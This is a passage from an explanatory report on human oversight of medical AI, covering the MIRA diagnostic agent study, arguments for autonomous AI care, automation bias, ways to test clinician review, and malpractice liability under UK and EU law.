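This looks like a very high *f*, but it isn't quite the same, because the tool was commenting on an officer's plan and she may have had unrecorded reasons for following its advice only in part. Even so, the result suggests that patients can do worse when clinicians are free to disregard good advice. The trial had no group treated on the software's advice alone, so it can't show how much worse, if at all, patients did because of that freedom.

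### An AI agent against emergency doctors

MIRA is a research system that works inside a simulated hospital record. It interviews the patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared it with doctors on 311 emergency cases reconstructed from a Boston hospital's records. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a more junior group, closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department.

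The doctors and MIRA worked under the same conditions, but these differed from an emergency department's. Another language model played the patients, answering questions in text from the original notes, whereas real patients forget things, contradict themselves and look ill. The researchers also left out patients whose diagnosis became clear only later in their stay. Every patient in the comparison had one of eight diseases, so it can't show how often MIRA would diagnose a serious disease in someone who had none of the eight.

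MIRA also had more information, because it ordered about 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified doctors ordered 28%. Wei Xing, a mathematician quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), thinks the extra information could explain some of MIRA's lead, which came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. The hospital's data are available to registered researchers, so the underlying model may have seen some of the cases in training, though Ferber's team considers this unlikely.

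In a separate test, MIRA decided whether to admit the patients in 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). It admitted all 38 who needed admission, and also nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Because the test included only 38 patients who needed admission, MIRA's true rate of missed admissions could still be as high as about 8%.

The diagnostic result still has some value. As The Decoder points out, the model behind MIRA was already outdated when the study appeared, so a newer one might do better. But no doctor reviewed MIRA's decisions before the researchers scored them, so the study compares MIRA with doctors and doesn't show whether a doctor would have improved its results. Ferber and colleagues recommend that MIRA's treatment advice still require a physician's approval.

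### The case for removing the reviewer

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that this approval may become a source of harm. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI working alone will probably provide better care than doctors, with or without AI. These parts are taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

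The argument is that AI will become consistently more accurate than doctors at these tasks and that doctors are poor judges of when to trust a model, so their corrections will do more harm than good. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the evidence, which includes Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and a test of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, against 76% for physicians using it. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

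Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. Two of the article's four authors also have a financial interest in its conclusion. One runs an AI clinic company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The investor's firm, Khosla Ventures, hosts a copy of the article's opening on its website.

More basically, the argument depends on reviewers continuing to overturn correct outputs at much the same rate as the system improves. If a doctor learns that the system is right 99% of the time, she may hardly ever override it, and if she never does, the error rate stays at 1%. Her review is then useless, but it does no harm unless it delays treatment. The remaining objection is the cost of her time, which is still a serious concern where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, and patients there may have to choose between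 software and a long wait.

The error rate can also change. Suppose a system normally errs in 1% of cases, but a faulty update raises this to 20%. On the figures in the table, a reviewer with *f* = 1% adds 0.4 percentage points of error on a normal day and removes 11.2 on a day with the fault. Her review would reduce errors overall if the fault lasted more than about 12 days a year. This assumes that she still catches 60% of errors after months of seeing hardly any, which the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt.

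### What accuracy scores leave out

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte of the AMA responded to the JAMA article by asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. His question appeals to intuition, but MIRA's results provide little evidence against his point. MIRA had only a marginal lead in pulmonary embolism, which can cause chest pain, and heart attack was not among the eight diseases tested.

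The better argument for clinicians is that the tests leave out information they would normally gather themselves. Thomas Buckley, who helped lead a study in which another AI model outperformed physicians at clinical reasoning, says in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* that some of what doctors do, such as a physical examination, is still hard or impossible for AI. David Liebovitz, a physician at Northwestern, mentions tone of voice and body language. A doctor who notices that a patient winces when he says he feels fine has information the software lacks, so her override is more likely to be right. Her *d* could therefore be higher on a real ward than in any written test.

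The scores also leave out patients' values. If an AI recommends the guideline's first-choice treatment and a doctor chooses another because her patient cares more about side effects than about a few extra months of life, a test would count her decision as an error.

These are good reasons to involve a clinician, but they don't all support giving her the final decision on a diagnosis. She could examine the abdomen and enter her findings for the software to weigh with everything else. MIRA already depended on this kind of help, because the examination findings it requested came from notes that hospital staff had written years before. Software of the kind McDougall proposed could also take the patient's priorities into account. A final veto is most useful for information that is hard to record, such as a doctor's feeling that the patient's account doesn't make sense.

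For some tasks, a clinician has little to add. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, recalls in the TechTarget article that he used to count blood cells under a microscope, which took 30 minutes to an hour and was notoriously error-prone. A machine now does it more accurately. He calls this true collaboration between human and machine, because it takes work away from him.

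## What would make human oversight effective, and who answers when it fails?

Most rules that require human oversight assume that the overseer can do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms, and found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that this oversight protects anyone.

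### The case against relying on an overseer

Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, and that requiring them to do so makes flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court was worried about errors and bias, but it let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any decision, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. He thinks an agency that often has to override its algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

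He also explains why more training won't fully solve the problem. Institutions usually buy a system because it outperforms their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to check its work. Judging someone else's prediction can also be harder than making one's own.

Green was writing about governments, which have often adopted algorithms without an outside check. Many medical devices must pass review by the FDA or a notified body, so a bad device is less likely to be accepted solely on a promise of human oversight. His criticism applies much better to the American exemption for decision-support software, which excuses a product from FDA review because the doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations.

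Doctors and health researchers have made similar criticisms. In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance and suggest designing systems to support it. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, also warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs.

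In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues call the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance" and say that a single reviewer can't detect some harms. Suppose a sepsis alert misses 10% of cases in one group of patients and 20% in another. A doctor who treats ten septic patients from each group in a year would expect one miss in the first group and two in the second, a difference she couldn't distinguish from chance. Only somebody with the whole hospital's data could find the problem. They also say that oversight which assumes a clinician is always available is unrealistic in many poorer countries and may even add to the risk there.

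The evidence suggests that human oversight is unreliable and that its quality depends on the task and the working conditions. Calling it "symbolic" in general is too strong, because clinicians who could read the heart trace themselves rejected about three-quarters of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation.

### Remedies and their tests

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but calls how much an open empirical question. Hospitals may not be collecting much evidence on it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Some of the hospitals may have had one that the studies didn't mention.

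| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinician decides before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments outside medicine |
| Software shows how uncertain it is | Little evidence for the display alone |
| Software and clinicians divide the cases | Large randomised trial in breast screening |
| Hospital plants known errors to measure detection | Established in airport security; mainly a proposal for clinical AI |
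| Hospital tracks review times and overrides | Easy to collect, hard to interpret |
| Second program warns the reviewer | One small trial with planted errors |
| Doctor signs off an AI consultation later | Simulated consultations, and agreement rates from Utah |

Asking the clinician to decide first should stop the software's answer from becoming her starting point. If she has already written "benign cyst" and the software then warns of cancer, she has to resolve the disagreement. Green calls this approach promising and cites experiments in which it helped people use algorithms better, though the participants weren't clinicians doing clinical work. The hospital could also compare her first answer, the software's answer and her final answer with the eventual diagnosis to see whether she corrects errors or adds them.

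However, she has to do the whole task herself, so the software saves her no time. A hospital could limit the extra work by asking for a first answer in one case in ten. The method also can't help when the sepsis alert flags a patient nobody suspected of having sepsis, since there is no earlier judgement to record.

Showing uncertainty is meant to direct the clinician's attention to the cases that need it. This works only if the numbers are accurate, meaning the software is right in about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. A score that is accurate in one hospital may be misleading in another with different patients. Qazi and colleagues didn't test their traffic-light display by itself, so their trial doesn't show whether such displays work.

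Dividing the cases has the best support, from the MASAI trial of breast screening. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for leaving low-risk cases entirely to software. A narrower job may also be easier to do well. The legal scholar Nicholson Price recommends giving clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, with training and continued monitoring, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Otherwise, he argues, oversight may interfere with their other work or set them up to fail.

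A hospital can directly measure how often reviewers catch the software's errors by planting some. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage and recording whether the screener notices. Suppose a hospital added 100 wrong results to 10,000 genuine outputs, and its reviewers caught 60 of them. Their true detection rate for such errors would probably be between 50% and 69%. The hospital would have to withdraw each planted result before anyone used it to treat a patient. If the software normally erred in 1% of cases, the test would roughly double the number of errors reviewers saw, which might make them more alert than usual. The planted errors should be copies of mistakes the software has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

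Review times are useful mainly for showing when careful review was impossible. If a careful review takes 90 seconds, a doctor who receives 200 outputs an hour would need five hours to review them. But a long review time doesn't prove that she was thinking about the case, and if managers set a minimum time, she may leave the screen open until it passes.

Setting targets for how often doctors override software would be worse. Green describes official guidance suggesting that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. Suppose software is wrong in one case in 100 and a hospital expects its doctors to override it in five. At least four of those overrides would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

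A second program can support the reviewer without getting tired, as the traffic light did in the Qazi trial, but it offers little protection against mistakes that both programs make.

Delayed sign-off lets the doctor review an AI consultation when she has time, before the patient receives any advice. In 2025 Google researchers tested this with g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews the patient but leaves the diagnosis and treatment plan for a doctor to approve. In text consultations with actors playing patients, g-AMIE's interviews led to better decisions than interviews by human clinicians under the same restrictions. Real patients may be harder to interview, and, as with Doctronic's renewals, a doctor who reads only what the software collected can't notice what it failed to ask. The delay also makes this method unsuitable for emergencies.

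### Who absorbs the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human.

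Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time, but he and the vendors had put it into use. The detective may well have been careless, but the objection is that blaming only him and his commanding officer left the people who chose the software with no reason to choose differently.

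*Clinician in the loop* (2026), a BMJ analysis by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, shows how a doctor could end up in the same position. An endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she follows the tool, the patient may have a needless and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancer. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors in legal claims, has warned that clinicians may become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes, according to WireByte's *AI in Healthcare* (2026).

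### What mock jurors think

Experiments in the United States suggest that doctors have reason to worry about overruling the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American experiments as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation, whereas legal scholars had argued that following unusual advice would expose doctors to lawsuits. They ran their own trial because in some countries court-appointed experts, not jurors, determine liability.

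Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes another experiment, in which members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in both cases, so agreeing with the software offered some protection.

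Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, and the software flags nine of them along with 50 healthy ones. Only 15% of its flags are right, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct, but a juror who hears only about the flag that was right can't know this without the error rates.

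The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's working method affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who used AI and missed an abnormality after reading the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought that the radiologist who read it once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A radiologist who recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer would presumably be blamed less too. Because both versions ended in the same missed diagnosis, the experiment doesn't show that a second reading improves accuracy. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that practices would have to weigh lower liability against longer reading times.

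The mock jurors read a short summary without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses, and many real claims never reach a jury. The incentive could still affect doctors who never go to court, because they respond to what they expect a jury to think. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, told Radiology Business that the cost of disagreeing with AI is too high. If so, liability encourages doctors to defer to AI, which oversight is supposed to prevent.

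### Who answers in law?

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* gives the fullest account of English law on the subject. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published this legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Software has no legal personality, so a patient has to sue a person or an organisation.

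For doctors, the Bolam test will probably remain central, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Under this test, a doctor has taken reasonable care if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. She may be found negligent if she doesn't understand the AI tool or doesn't check its output properly. Refusing to use AI may also be negligent, for example if a radiologist rejects effective tumour-detection software without good reason.

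An NHS trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it stays responsible for their care even when someone else provides part of it. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that if a trust buys a diagnostic tool that harms a patient, it can't escape liability by blaming the developer. It can try to recover the damages from the developer afterwards. The trust is also liable for its employees' negligence, so a negligent doctor would rarely have to pay the damages personally, though she could still lose her reputation or face her professional regulator.

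Liability is less clear when a doctor reasonably relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong. Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that the doctor wasn't negligent and the claim should fail. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement to mean that an organisation with a non-delegable duty will probably be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI to be used. The patient may therefore have a stronger claim based on the trust's own duty than on the doctor's conduct, but few cases about AI have reached the courts.

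The developer may also owe the patient a duty. Mandagere cites the statement's example of software that interprets scans. Its developer may be responsible if it knew or should have known that errors were probable, hard for radiologists to detect and likely to cause harm. This works against the crumple zone, because the harder a mistake is for a radiologist to catch, the stronger the case against the company that relied on her to catch it.

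Product liability would be simpler for patients because they wouldn't have to prove that anybody was careless. But the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective goods, and software on its own probably doesn't count, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A sepsis alert inside a record system probably wouldn't qualify, though an insulin pump would. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

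The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law and applies to products placed on the market after that date. A patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. One wrong answer may not be enough to prove a defect. If the maker of a retinal screener has disclosed that the device misses 13% of cases, a single miss doesn't show that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

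Many people in British healthcare are less confident in the law than the taskforce is. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the National Commission received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and that between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents thought the liability framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been unusually worried. Both views could also be right, since judges may be able to resolve each case fairly even if doctors can't predict how.

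### What would a testable standard require?

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports on a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that sets four conditions for effective oversight. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A hospital can easily claim to meet all four, so a standard would have to specify how to check that claim.

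| Condition | What a hospital might declare | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Staff have completed the training | Show staff cases outside the tool's validated use and count how many they recognise |
| Time | Clinicians have enough time for review | Time a careful review and compare it with the number of outputs per shift |
| Authority | Policy permits overrides | Follow up past overrides and ask staff anonymously what happened to them |
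| Ability to intervene | The system has a stop control | Stage a fault without warning and time how long staff take to reach a safe state |

A clinician could pass all these tests and still miss the software's mistakes. A standard would therefore also need to require tests of how many planted errors she corrects and how many outputs known to be correct she wrongly overturns. Suppose a hospital shows that its reviewers correct at least 50% of errors and overturn no more than 1% of correct outputs. By the formula in the previous section, a reviewer who only just met those limits would reduce total errors only if the software was wrong in more than about 2% of cases. One pass mark can't suit every product, so a general standard could specify the method and leave the limits to standards for particular devices. Setting those limits would also require weighing missed disease against false alarms.

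The assessor would need records that show what the clinician saw. A log showing that someone clicked "approve" doesn't show whether they could have known the output was wrong. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, which Knight wrote for a company that sells software to health insurers, recommends keeping the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision. Such records would also help in court. Mandagere notes that judges may treat a patient's evidence generously if a developer or professional failed to record something they should have. Clyde & Co advises doctors to write down why they used an AI and why they agreed with its output. If hospitals required a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, agreeing would no longer involve less paperwork.

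Someone other than the manufacturer and the hospital should run the tests, since both would benefit from a pass. Green wants government agencies to publish evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A medical standard could similarly require test results before launch and again after a major update or staffing change. If the reviewers failed, the manufacturer could no longer count them as a safeguard in its risk assessment and would have to show that the software was safe enough without them.
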